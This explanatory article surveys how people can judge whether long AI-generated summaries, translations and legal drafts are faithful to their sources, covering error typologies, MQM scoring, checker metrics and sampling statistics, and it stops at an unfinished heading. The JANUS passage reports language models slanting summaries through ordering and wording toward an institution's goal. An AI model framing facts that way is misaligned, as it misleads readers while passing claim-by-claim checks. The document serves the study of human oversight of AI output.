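# Judging whether long AI outputs are faithful when no one can check all of them

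## What faithfulness means and why length makes it hard to check

A text is faithful if it agrees with the source or instructions behind it. A summary should agree with the document it condenses, and a translation with its original. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce such texts at lengths that used to take people weeks or months, including summaries of whole novels, translations of very long documents, and drafts of contracts and court filings. Someone is still responsible for the result, but often has no time to compare every sentence with its source.

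### Agreement with the source, agreement with the world

Factuality, unlike faithfulness, is whether a text agrees with the world. The difference is clearest when the source is wrong. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for invented content in model output, gives the example of a document that puts the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers "Paris", the answer is true but unfaithful. The correct reply is "Mars", because the question is about what the document says, even though the document is wrong.

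Real documents also depart from common knowledge. *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, a guide for people who build such systems, mentions contracts that define a term in a non-standard sense and medical instructions that differ from the usual guidelines because they concern one patient. If a summary restores the standard meaning, checking it against a reference book won't reveal the error. Translators also have a duty to notice mistakes in the original. UCLouvain's *TAS 2.0 annotation manual* (2021), a scheme for marking translation errors, has a category for failing to identify a mistake or inconsistency in the source text.

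Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that researchers had no consensus on whether a summary may add true information that is not in the source. They favoured allowing additions that were correct and improved the summary, although more than 90% of the additions they found in model summaries of the time were wrong. People who explain research papers to a general audience also add background that the papers lack, and *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) shows that a check against the source alone counts this background as unsupported even when it is accurate.

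Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, offer the most exact treatment. Let D be the source document, E the body of outside knowledge and s a sentence of the summary. Then s is:

- supported if D alone implies s
- contradicting if D implies that s is false
- fabricated if D implies neither s nor its opposite, and D and E together do not imply s either
- "out-dependent" if D alone does not imply s but D and E together do

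In their example of the last category, an article reports that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary credits him with six Masters titles. Only a reader who knows that the jacket goes to the Masters champion can confirm the summary. Across 2,044 summary sentences, about 9% on average were out-dependent, while even leading models of the time such as GPT-5 hallucinated in about 6%. Whether a reviewer counts out-dependent sentences as errors can therefore change the measured error rate as much as hallucinations do, so the reviewer needs to decide this before counting.

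The reviewer also needs to know what the source is. For a summary, it is the document being summarized, and for a translation, it is the original text. A legal draft has several sources, including the client's instructions, the facts of the matter, the precedents (earlier documents that serve as models) and the authorities it cites. A brief can follow its instructions exactly, get the facts right and still rely on a court judgment that does not support its point.

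### False statements, omissions and misleading truths

The most obvious failure is a statement that misreports the source. Reviewers usually check for this one claim at a time, where a claim is a single statement in the output that they can check on its own. The sentence "the tenant breached the lease by missing three payments and subletting without permission" contains at least two claims, and one could be wrong even if the other is right.

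An omission is something the output should have carried over from the source but did not. Huidrom and Belz (2023) reviewed the existing classifications of content errors in generated text and found almost complete agreement on omission, addition and substitution as the three top-level types. Unlike the other two, an omission leaves nothing on the page to check, so a reviewer can confirm every claim in a summary without noticing that it skipped a chapter. The standard for a translation is simple, since nearly everything should carry over. But a summary of a novel has to leave out more than 99% of the text, so deciding what counts as an omission requires judging what mattered.

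True statements can also mislead when taken together. The US Supreme Court distinguished this from silence in *Macquarie v. Moab*, a 2024 case about what companies must disclose to investors. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example, as SCOTUSblog relates it, is a child who eats a whole cake. Never mentioning it is a pure omission, while admitting only to having had dessert is a half-truth.

A summary can mislead even when all its text is copied from the source. For *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022), Zhang, Wan and Bansal had people examine 1,600 news summaries that 16 programs had assembled entirely from sentences or fragments of the original articles. The annotators found a faithfulness problem in 30.3% of them. One article described an Indian army team that planned to clear rubbish from Mount Everest. A program joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", but the climbers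 had died trying to reach the summit. Many of the other problems were milder, such as a "he" or a "but" that referred to something the summary left out. Still, 4.9% of the summaries misled readers without any fault of that kind, for instance by selecting passages that conveyed a very different mood from the article's.

More recent models are unfaithful in subtler ways. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations six facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable, and asked for a short summary. They did this twice for each of 160 scenarios, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly changed which facts appeared, moving the gap in coverage between favourable and unfavourable facts by about three percentage points at most. It had more effect on order and wording. Every model put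 favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones more often, by roughly 4 to 17 percentage points, and the phrasing always tilted towards the goal, as when "just $8,900" reports a figure accurately but makes it sound small. A reviewer who checks each claim against the source would pass nearly all of this.

### The arithmetic of length

None of these failures is special to long texts. Length changes how much of the checking anyone can do.

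Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. At 240 words a minute, a 90,000-word book takes six and a quarter hours to read. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would need between five and about eight and a half hours. These times cover one reading for ordinary understanding, before any comparison with the output. People reading English as a second language are slower, which matters for anyone comparing a translation with its original. Skimming is a poor alternative because readers who exceed 1,000 words a minute lose much of the meaning, according to earlier work that Brysbaert cites.

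*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested AI summaries of 26 recent books. The books averaged 121,467 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 90,000 words, an ordinary length for a novel. The summaries averaged 594 tokens, or about two minutes' reading, and each yielded about 24 claims. A summary that short is easy to read, but the evidence for its claims is hard to find because it may lie anywhere in the book or be spread across several chapters. Kim and colleagues therefore hired people who had already read the books for pleasure, since paying someone to read each one for the purpose would have cost too much. Even those readers struggled to cite passages for some claims, and one remarked that the only accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book.

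A translation pairs a long source with a long output, and its difficulty is nearly the reverse. The evidence for each segment (the unit that a reviewer checks, usually a sentence) is easy to find because it sits in the matching place in the original, but there is far more to read. For a 90,000-word book and a translation of about the same length, just reading both takes twelve and a half hours. At 18 words per sentence, the book has 5,000 segments, and a reviewer who spends a minute on each needs over 80 hours. Checking segment by segment can also miss faults that only show when distant passages are compared, such as a defined term translated one way on page 10 and another way on page 300.

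Legal drafts fit neither pattern well. The instructions may be one page long and the draft a hundred, and the reviewer has to check every citation against another document.

### How many errors, or any at all?

A reviewer short of time can ask what share of the claims or segments in a long output is wrong, which is the error rate, or whether any serious error is left. A publisher choosing between two translation systems mostly needs the error rate, while a lawyer about to sign a contract needs to know whether a serious error remains.

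A text with a low error rate can still contain a serious error. If one unit in a thousand contains a serious error and errors are independent of one another, the chance that a text of *n* units has none is 0.999 to the power *n*. That is about 98% for a summary of 24 claims, but under 1% for a translation of 5,000 segments, where the expected number of serious errors is five. Estimating the rate requires a fair sample, but finding the last serious error requires searching either the whole text or the places where an error would do the most damage.

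Researchers commonly treat a summary as unfaithful if a single sentence in it lacks support, but people who are supposed to apply that rule seem to drift towards a more lenient one. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels follow the strict rule. They had five language models judge each sentence in four well-known collections of summaries. They then compared the human labels with the minimum of these verdicts, which fails a summary for one bad sentence, and with the mean, which gives partial credit. In two collections, the human labels tracked the mean more closely than the minimum with all five models. In the other two, this held for three of the five models.

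The judging models also make mistakes, so the researchers checked by hand a few dozen summaries that people had judged faithful but all five models had judged unfaithful. Between 50% and 89% of the sentences the models flagged, depending on the collection, really were unfaithful. The samples are small, but they suggest that a text judged faithful as a whole is often only mostly faithful.

### Measuring a checker

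Since people cannot read everything, many reviewers turn to an automated checker, a program (now usually a language model) that judges whether an output is faithful. Judging the checker takes a few measures, and a real case makes them easier to follow. Kim and colleagues gave checkers 723 claims from summaries of seven books, of which human readers had marked 69 unfaithful and 654 faithful. The best checker, a 2024 model with the whole book in front of it, reached an F1 score (explained below) of 0.582 on unfaithful claims and 0.955 on faithful ones. Working back from those scores, and assuming that the checker gave a verdict on every claim, yields these counts:

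| | Checker flags the claim | Checker passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is unfaithful | 41 | 28 | 69 |
| Claim is faithful | 31 | 623 | 654 |
| Total | 72 | 651 | 723 |

Prevalence is the share of checked units that contain an error, here 69 of 723, or 9.5%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real errors that the checker flags, 41 of 69, or 59%. Specificity is the share of correct units that the checker does not flag, 623 of 654, or 95%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 41 of 72, or 57%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.58 here. It falls sharply if either is low.

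Accuracy alone would overstate how useful this checker is. It was right on 664 of the 723 claims, or 92%, but a program that passed every claim would have scored 90%. The checker did reduce the share of unfaithful claims, from 9.5% of all claims to 4.3% of those it passed. But it still passed 28 unfaithful claims, which matters to someone who needs to know whether any serious error is left.

Precision also depends on how common errors are, so it falls as models make fewer of them. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a checker given 10,000 claims, only 1% of them unfaithful, would catch 59 of the 100 errors and raise about 470 false alarms. Only one flag in nine would be right. Precision measured on a test set with many errors is therefore a poor guide to how the checker will perform on text with fewer.

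### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the underlying problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires.

That definition is about difficulty, but the problem with long texts is more often quantity. A competent bilingual reader can judge any one sentence of a translation but cannot judge 5,000 of them in an afternoon. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite both Bowman's definition and an earlier one from Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016), which concerns making effective use of limited human oversight. They argue that the volume of AI-generated research code threatens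 to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work exceeds what experts can understand. They know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of output. Some experiments come close by limiting time. Bowman and colleagues, for example, gave people five minutes and an AI assistant to answer questions about a 5,000-word story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

Evidence on what a reviewer can still establish comes from several fields that rarely cite one another. Translators have error standards, chiefly MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a shared list of error types with a scoring method. Statisticians know what a sample of a given size can prove, and translation services and litigation teams have routines for drawing samples. Researchers have measured how much expert readers agree and have run controlled tests of automated checkers and of debate and critique,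 in which AI systems argue or point out faults to a human judge. Court records contain some of the errors that no reviewer caught.

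## How the translation industry classifies and scores errors

Translation companies were judging long texts from partial checks before language models made the problem common. A reviewer compares a sample with the original, marks the errors and turns them into a score, which helps the client decide whether to accept the work. The industry long had no common way of doing this. MQM grew out of QTLaunchpad, an EU research project, in 2014, and the MQM Council, a volunteer group of specialists, has developed it since 2016. The Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly contest between translation systems, has used MQM for human evaluation since 2021. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes how MQM applies to both human and machine translation.

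### Seven kinds of error

MQM sorts errors into seven top-level categories, which it calls dimensions:

- terminology: the wrong term for the subject or the client
- accuracy: content that does not correspond to the original
- linguistic conventions: grammar, spelling and punctuation
- style: awkward wording, or wording that breaks the client's style guide
- locale conventions: the wrong format for dates, currencies or addresses in the reader's country
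- audience appropriateness: content that does not suit the intended readers
- design and markup: faulty layout, formatting or links

Accuracy is the category closest to faithfulness. Its main subtypes are mistranslation, omission and addition, and the full list divides these further. Mistranslation, for example, includes "false friends", words that look like a word in the other language but mean something else. Accuracy, like faithfulness, is judged against the source. *Critical error categories and examples*, guidelines for a 2021 research competition, applies this standard even to abusive language. Preserving an insult is not an error, but it is a critical error when "a band of brothers" becomes "a band of bastards".

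Whether something counts as an error also depends on what the client ordered. *MQM Terminology*, published by the web standards body W3C, defines an error as a violation of a rule of good writing or translation "according to specifications". For example, an English article may explain that Hungarians put the family name first. A translator working into Hungarian can drop the explanation because Hungarian readers already know this, and a reviewer should not mark it as an omission.

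### Severity

Each error also receives a severity, which reflects its effect on the use of the text. Lommel and colleagues give four levels and the usual penalty multiplier for each:

- neutral (0): a change the reviewer would merely prefer, or an error that is not the translator's fault
- minor (1): an error with limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is
- major (5): an error that seriously affects any of these, because it changes the meaning or because it appears somewhere prominent
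- critical (25): an error that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm

In many systems a single critical error fails the text, whatever its score.

An error's type does not determine its severity. In *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics*, Prieto Ramos (2023) points out that a punctuation mistake can be harmless in one sentence and critical in another. His scheme for legal translation in international institutions rates errors as minor, significant, major or critical, with examples from translations into Spanish. A wrong year in the first of several references to a date is significant. A definition that turns for-profit organisations into non-profit ones is major. A translation that turns $870,941 of interest into 870.94 million dollars is critical, because someone may have to pay the larger amount.

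### From errors to a score

The calculation starts with a penalty total. The reviewer multiplies each error by its severity and by a weight for its type, then adds up the results. The weights are often all 1, but a client can raise them, for instance to make accuracy count for more than style in a legal text. The rest follows from the length of the sample:

- points per 1,000 words = penalty total × 1,000 ÷ words in the sample
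- raw score = 100 − 100 × penalty total ÷ words in the sample
- calibrated score = 100 − points per 1,000 words × (100 − pass mark) ÷ tolerance

The tolerance is the number of points per 1,000 words that the client will accept. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a client might accept five for legal translation and 28 for technical help that users write for one another. On the raw scale, these limits are 99.5 and 97.2, which are hard to interpret and differ for every kind of text. Calibration rescales the scores so that the limit always equals the same pass mark.

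With a tolerance of five points, a pass mark of 85 and all type weights at 1, three samples score as follows:

| Sample | Penalty points | Points per 1,000 words | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 words, four minor errors and one major | 9 | 4.5 | 99.55 | 86.5 |
| The same sample with one critical error added | 34 | 17 | 98.3 | 49 |
| 20,000 words, one critical error and nothing else | 25 | 1.25 | 99.875 | 96.25 |

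The critical error makes the short sample fail but hardly affects the long one's score, so the long one passes comfortably unless the automatic-fail rule applies. Without that rule, any sample of 5,000 words or more passes at these settings with a lone critical error. A 90,000-word book could contain 18 critical errors and still score exactly 85.

The score therefore measures the error rate. The automatic-fail rule checks whether the text contains any serious error, though it can only catch errors in the part that someone has read. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) graded machine translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen in two ways, once by score alone and once with automatic failure for any critical error. On one treatise, quality was high either way. On expository passages from another, which had no earlier translation, the models reached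 a similar average score but were less reliable, which the average did not fully capture.

### Where the numbers come from

The multipliers 1, 5 and 25 are a convention. Lommel and colleagues say that penalties should rise steeply with severity, but they leave the values to each user. Researchers still use the standard set, as in *LQM* (2026), but many organisations have chosen others:

- The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) multiplies minor, major and critical errors by 50, 150 and 1,500, and divides by characters instead of words.
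- Prieto Ramos deducts 1, 2, 3 or 5 points and can disqualify a text for a critical error.
- The company Translated, whose records *A Bayesian approach to translators' reliability assessment* (2022) analyses, counts a minor error as 1 and a major error as 2.
- *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) gives a critical error 100 points.

One major error thus counts as much as five minor ones under standard MQM, three at the Parliament and two at Translated. The number of severity levels also varies. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) dropped the critical level because it found no meaningful difference between critical and major errors in fluent machine translations of highly original material.

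The five-to-one ratio has some support. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators marked the errors in each segment and gave it an overall score. The ratio of major to minor penalties that best reproduced those scores was 4.8. This suggests that the standard ratio describes annotators' impressions well, but it can't show whether a major error does five times as much damage as a minor one.

Organisations also tune their scores to reviewers' impressions. Lommel and colleagues describe a typical case in which an organisation's evaluators had been marking errors for years but judging acceptability by overall impression, so a translation with two or three errors could fail and one with twenty could pass. The organisation worked out how many errors, on average, marked the border between acceptable and unacceptable. It then tried several sets of weights and multipliers, chose the set whose results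 came closest to that border, and tested it on new translations.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) formally endorsed this approach in February 2024 by publishing ISO 5060. According to Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality*, the standard took four years to develop and involved participants from more than 30 countries. Its seven categories match MQM's. It adds guidance on the evaluation process, including who qualifies as an evaluator, what to specify beforehand, and how to treat critical and repeated errors, draw a sample and settle disputes.

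ISO's *Translation services — Evaluation of translation output* (2024) covers only evaluation by humans, but the translations they evaluate can be human, raw machine output or machine output that a person has corrected. A company that sells an automated checker can therefore borrow the standard's error categories but cannot cite it as support for the checker's verdicts. Balbo explains in *ISO 5060:2024* that translation companies cannot be certified as compliant, because the standard contains guidance and not requirements. Users decide for themselves which errors count as critical. Balbo's example of a critical error is a single wrong number in a medical translation, which could endanger a patient.

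A standard of this kind records what experienced professionals agree on. It gives clients and suppliers shared categories for discussing errors, although reviewers often disagree about which category fits. This agreement does not prove that scores predict harm. Proving that would require following texts after delivery and comparing their scores with what went wrong, such as patients taking the wrong dose or companies going to court over a clause.

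### Why tolerance does not grow in step with length

The formulas above allow twice as many errors in a text twice as long, but reviewers seem to tolerate fewer. One large institution told Lommel and colleagues that a single major mistranslation was enough to fail a one-page sample. Its evaluators wanted to fail a seven-page text at three or four such errors, while the formula allowed seven.

Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, replace the straight line with a curve:

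E(x) = a ln(1 + bx)

Here x is the number of words in the sample, E is the number of penalty points allowed, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constants a and b come from asking a client how many points are acceptable at two different lengths. In their example, a client accepts five points in 1,000 words and two points in 250. That gives a = 3.688 and b = 0.00288, and the allowance then grows more and more slowly:

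| Words | Points allowed, straight line | Points allowed, curve | Curve, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 15.0 | 0.75 |
| 90,000 | 450 | 20.5 | 0.23 |

The score becomes the pass mark plus (100 − pass mark) × (1 − penalty points ÷ points allowed). The 2,000-word sample with nine points, which passed with 86.5, now fails with about 81. The single critical error in 20,000 words lowers the score to 75 instead of 96.25, so the text fails even without the automatic rule.

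The evidence for the curve comes partly from a survey in which Gladkoff and colleagues asked quality managers at three large companies how many minor errors they would accept in samples of various lengths. The managers were told to answer by feel, without calculating. One client accepted exactly one error per page in samples of two, three, four and five pages, then six errors in seven pages, seven in ten and eight in twenty. The curve fits these seven points far better than a straight line does, but the tolerance levels off only after five pages, or about 1,250 words. The managers also knew that the researchers did not want proportional answers, which may have discouraged them from giving any. Gladkoff and colleagues acknowledge the small number of clients and the risk of bias.

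Records of actual reviews avoid that problem. Pantcheva, in *Rethinking LQE Metrics*, analysed a little over 8,000 reviews from one project at the translation company RWS, covering more than 30 languages. Reviewers had marked errors and rated their overall experience of the text from 1 to 100. A rating of 80 corresponded to about 15 penalty points per 1,000 words in samples under 500 words, but only 8 in samples of 2,000 to 4,000 words. Reviewers therefore rated long samples more harshly than short ones with the same error rate.

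Chance may explain part of that gap. In a 200-word sample, one minor error amounts to five points per 1,000 words, so a good translation can by chance get a high penalty even though the reviewer rates it well. The data were also uneven, since 84% of the samples were close to 1,000 words, and Pantcheva noticed that reviewers in some cultures avoided giving low ratings. Even so, the survey and the reviews support the same conclusion.

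The reason is less clear. Lommel and colleagues suggest that readers become more alert to errors after noticing a few. Gladkoff and colleagues cite the Weber–Fechner law, under which a sensation grows with the logarithm of its stimulus. But under that law, the fifteenth error would be less jarring than the first, which on its own seems to justify more tolerance in a long text.

This evidence covers only texts much shorter than a book. The survey went up to 20 pages, or 5,000 words, and the RWS samples up to 4,000 words. If the example curve were extended to a 90,000-word book, a translation would fail with 21 minor errors, or roughly one in every 240 sentences, a standard few publishers could enforce. Gladkoff and colleagues suspect that the curve changes shape at that length, but leave the question to future research. They also warn that the curve may work less well for major errors, because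 these are too rare to form a smooth pattern.

### Applying the categories to summaries

MQM's designers had translation in mind. The W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* now aims to update it for generative AI, but still for judging translations. Gladkoff and colleagues expect their curve to work for AI summaries too, although they have not tested this. Most of the error categories carry over to other texts if the reviewer replaces "the original" with the document behind a summary, or with the instructions and facts behind a legal draft:

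| MQM category | In a summary | In a legal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | A claim that misreports the document | A clause that departs from the instructions or the facts |
| Addition | A claim without support in the document | A term that the client did not ask for |
| Omission | A missing point that mattered | A missing clause, condition or exception |
| Terminology | A loose word in place of the document's exact term | The wrong legal term, or two terms for one concept |
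| Linguistic conventions, style and audience | Much the same as in a translation | Much the same, with stricter conventions |
| Locale conventions | Seldom relevant | The conventions of the court or country |
| Design and markup | Seldom relevant | Numbering, schedules and signature blocks |

Omission is the error category that changes most when reviewers judge summaries instead of translations. Even for translations, *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* lists omission among the labels that annotators may find ambiguous without detailed guidelines. With a summary, the reviewer has to decide whether a missing point belonged there before judging how serious its absence is.

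MQM treats a departure from the specifications as an error, so the person who orders a summary can specify in advance what it must contain. For a report on a company that a client wants to buy, the list might include pending lawsuits, debts and any contract that ends when the owner changes. A reviewer can then check each item. Someone still has to know the source well enough to write the list, and two experts may write different ones.

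MQM has no obvious category for misleading selection and emphasis, because a translation follows the order and proportions of its original. Someone adapting MQM for summaries would need to add one and apply it to the summary as a whole. People who check book summaries have developed their own error types, some of which have no counterpart in translation.

The scoring formula works poorly for summaries of long texts. Translators usually divide the penalty by the number of words in the source, and using the translation's word count instead makes little difference when the two texts are about the same length. The book summaries that Kim and colleagues studied had about 440 words and 24 claims, for books of around 90,000 words. If all 24 claims contained a major error, the penalty would be 120 points, or 1.3 per 1,000 source words, and the summary would pass with a score of 96. If the penalty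 were divided by the summary's word count, a single major error would produce 11.4 points per 1,000 words, and the summary would fail with a score of 66. It would be clearer to report the share of claims with an error at each severity. Translation research has also used units other than words. One measure in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* divides penalties by the number of subtitle entries.

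### What a legal draft needs in addition

A legal draft often has no original to compare it with, and many of its sentences depend on other parts of the same document. MQM does not fully cover three things that need checking.

The reviewer has to confirm that the draft defines every term it treats as defined and uses each one only in its defined sense. A contract may, for example, define "Completion" in clause 1 as the day of signature, then use it in clause 9 to mean the day of payment.

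Cross-references raise a similar problem. If a drafter inserts a new clause 14, every later clause number goes up by one, and "subject to clause 14.2" may now point to the wrong rule or to nothing. Prieto Ramos has error types for wrong provision numbers and for inconsistent terms, which shows how much these errors matter in legal texts. A reviewer of a translation can look up the right number in the original, but a reviewer of a new draft has to read the clause it points to and decide whether that clause does what the reference requires.

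A reviewer has to look outside the document to check the authorities (statutes and court judgments) that a draft cites. Each judgment must exist, support the point it is cited for, and still be good law. Whether it exists and is still good law are questions of factuality, which MQM's accuracy category does not cover.

Omissions are hard to spot here too, because a client's instructions rarely mention everything a contract needs. A client who asks for a lease may not say who insures the building. A reviewer needs to know what leases normally contain, or have a good precedent at hand, to notice that the clause is missing.

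A draft's score also depends on how the reviewer counts repeated errors. Suppose a 40,000-word contract uses a defined term wrongly in 80 places, each a major error. Prieto Ramos penalises a repeated error of this kind once. With MQM's multipliers and the settings used earlier, the contract would then score 99.6. If the reviewer counts all 80 errors, it scores 70 and fails. Counting the error once is fair to a translator who made one wrong decision, but each of the 80 places may still need correcting, and any of them could cause a dispute.

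A document can pass on its average score despite a serious error. If the only error in a 10,000-word brief is an invented court judgment, and the reviewer marks it as critical, the brief scores 92.5 and passes. A law firm that adopts MQM's categories therefore also needs the automatic-fail rule and a list of the errors that trigger it. Someone also has to check every authority, since a sample could easily miss an invented one.

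## What the statistics of sampling can prove

A reviewer who reads 300 segments of a 10,000-segment translation has seen 3% of it. If those segments were chosen at random, the reviewer can use the errors in them to draw statistical conclusions about the rest. Reading only the opening chapter doesn't support such conclusions about later chapters.

### Estimating an error rate

Let p be the share of segments in the whole text that contain an error, and n the number of segments that the reviewer draws at random. The share of bad segments in the sample will differ from p by luck. In about 95% of samples, the difference will be smaller than this margin:

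margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p × (1 − p) is the variance of a single yes-or-no result. Dividing by n reflects the way lucky and unlucky draws cancel out as the sample grows. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. Rearranging gives the sample size for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

*Measuring Uncertainty in Translation Quality Evaluation (TQE)* (Gladkoff, Sorokina and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a very good translation with one error per page, or about 0.07 per sentence. To know the rate to within two percentage points, a reviewer needs 3.84 × 0.0651 ÷ 0.0004 = 625 sentences, or 42 pages. A margin of one point takes 2,500 sentences, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. A single page of 15 sentences gives a margin of 13 points, which is almost no information. The reviewer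 has to guess the error rate in advance, and too low a guess gives too small a sample. If the rate were 20%, a two-point margin would take 1,537 sentences instead of 625.

The length of the whole text does not appear in the formula. If 7% of sentences are bad, each random draw has a 7% chance of hitting one, whether the text has 5,000 sentences or five million. Length matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of the text, since less then remains to be guessed at. In that case, the margin shrinks by a factor of √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1)), where N is the number of sentences in the text. For a two-point margin at a 7% error rate, the reviewer then needs:

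| Sentences in the text | Sentences to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 385 |
| 5,000 | 556 |
| 50,000 | 618 |
| 1,000,000 | 625 |

Short jobs therefore take more checking relative to their length. In an example from Gladkoff and colleagues, a reviewer checks 400 words of a 1,000-word job and finds two minor errors. That is 0.085 errors per sentence with a margin of 0.088, so the true rate could be from zero to about 0.17 errors per sentence. Checking all 1,000 words would settle the rate for that job, but a client judging the translator's work in general would still have a sample of only 1,000 words.

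The same paper also simulates a different measure, the amount of editing a machine translation needs, and recommends samples of at least 200 sentences, or about 4,000 words. A sample of 200 sentences is too small to give the two-point margin at a 7% error rate, where the margin would be 3.5 points.

Severity multipliers make scores even less certain. The 2,000-word sample in the previous section, with four minor errors and one major, scored 86.5 against a pass mark of 85. If errors occur independently, the variance of the penalty total is roughly the sum of the squared penalties, here 4 × 1² + 5² = 29. The score therefore has a margin of error of about 16 points, mostly because of the one major error.

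Lommel and colleagues divide samples into three ranges. Below about 300 words in their text, or 500 in their diagram, they consider a quality score too uncertain to use and recommend the methods that factories use to accept or reject batches of goods. Above that, they use the ordinary linear score up to about 5,000 words and the curve for longer samples. The upper limit is based on readers' falling tolerance for errors, not on chance. The lower limit does concern chance, but the margin of error shrinks smoothly as samples grow, with no sharp change at 300 or 500 words. At a 7% error rate, the margin is about nine points for 500 words and still almost five for 2,000, a size that Lommel and colleagues say leaves significant uncertainty.

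### What a clean sample says about critical errors

Suppose the reviewer reads 300 random segments out of 10,000 and finds no critical error. Putting an error rate of zero into the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean that the text is certainly free of critical errors. A better method is to ask how high the rate could be without making such a clean sample very unlikely. If a share p of the segments is bad, the chance of drawing n good ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

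upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If a reviewer checks 300 segments and finds no critical errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, or about 100 critical errors in the whole text. This is a limit rather than an estimate, so the text may contain none, but the sample cannot rule out 90. If the reviewer finds one critical error, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 segments without a critical error.

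Finding a particular error is harder, and the chance of finding it depends heavily on the length of the text. If only one of the 10,000 segments is bad, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. The next table shows how this chance changes with the number of bad segments.

| Bad segments in 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one | Share of the text to read for a 95% chance of at least one |
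|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 95% |
| 5 | 14% | 45% |
| 20 | 46% | 14% |
| 100 | 95% | 3% |

These are the chances of drawing at least one bad segment, which would be enough to fail the text. To have a 95% chance of drawing all five bad segments in the second row, the reviewer would have to read 99% of the text.

### Errors that cluster

Errors in real texts cluster. Several people may have translated different parts, some chapters are harder than others, and one misunderstanding can cause a string of mistakes. Gladkoff and colleagues (2022) therefore describe an even spread of errors as the best case, and warn that clustered errors call for a much larger sample or even a full review.

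Whether they do depends on how the reviewer draws the sample. If the reviewer draws single segments at random from the whole text, the margin for the error rate is the same however the errors are arranged. Clustering does its damage when the reviewer draws whole pages or chapters, as most people prefer to, because sentences make more sense in context. Neighbouring sentences tend to be good or bad together, so the second sentence on a page adds less information than the first. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

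design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of sentences in each block, and r measures how alike sentences in the same block are, from 0 (no more alike than any other sentences) to 1 (all good or all bad). With pages of 15 sentences and an r of 0.1, the design effect is 2.4. The 42 pages then give a margin of about three points instead of the expected two, and reducing it to two takes 100 pages.

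Sampling whole pages also makes it easy to miss a cluster of errors altogether. If a book has 5,000 sentences and 50 bad ones, all on the same four pages, a random sample of 625 single sentences will almost certainly include at least one bad one. A random sample of 42 pages contains about as many sentences but has only a 42% chance of including any of the four pages. A reasonable compromise is to draw single sentences at random, read as much of the surrounding text as needed to understand them, and score only the ones drawn.

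### Looking harder where errors matter more

A reviewer often knows in advance which segments are risky. In stratified sampling, the reviewer divides the segments into groups, samples each group separately, and weights each result by the group's share of all segments. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 segments contain doses or sums of money, and 20% of these have an error, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%.

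A simple random sample of 400 segments measures the overall rate to within 1.9 points. But it includes only about 40 of the dangerous segments, so it measures the rate among them only to within 12 points. If the reviewer stratifies the sample and draws 200 segments from each group, the overall margin hardly changes, at 1.8 points, but the margin for the dangerous group, where an error would do the most harm, falls to 5.5.

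Risk-weighted sampling gives each segment its own chance of selection. The reviewer can estimate the total number of errors by counting each error found as 1 divided by the chance of drawing its segment. For instance, a reviewer might read all 500 segments of a contract that mention money and a random 2% of the other 9,500, which is 190 segments. If the reviewer finds six errors in the first group and one in the second, the six count as six and the one counts as 50, so the estimated total is 56, or 0.56% of the 10,000 segments. Dividing the seven errors found by the 690 segments read would give about 1%, nearly twice as much.

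The estimate of 50 is very uncertain because it rests on a single error. The method also requires every segment to have some chance of selection. If the reviewer never looks at the definitions section because it seems routine, no weighting can make up for that omission.

### Accepting or rejecting a text

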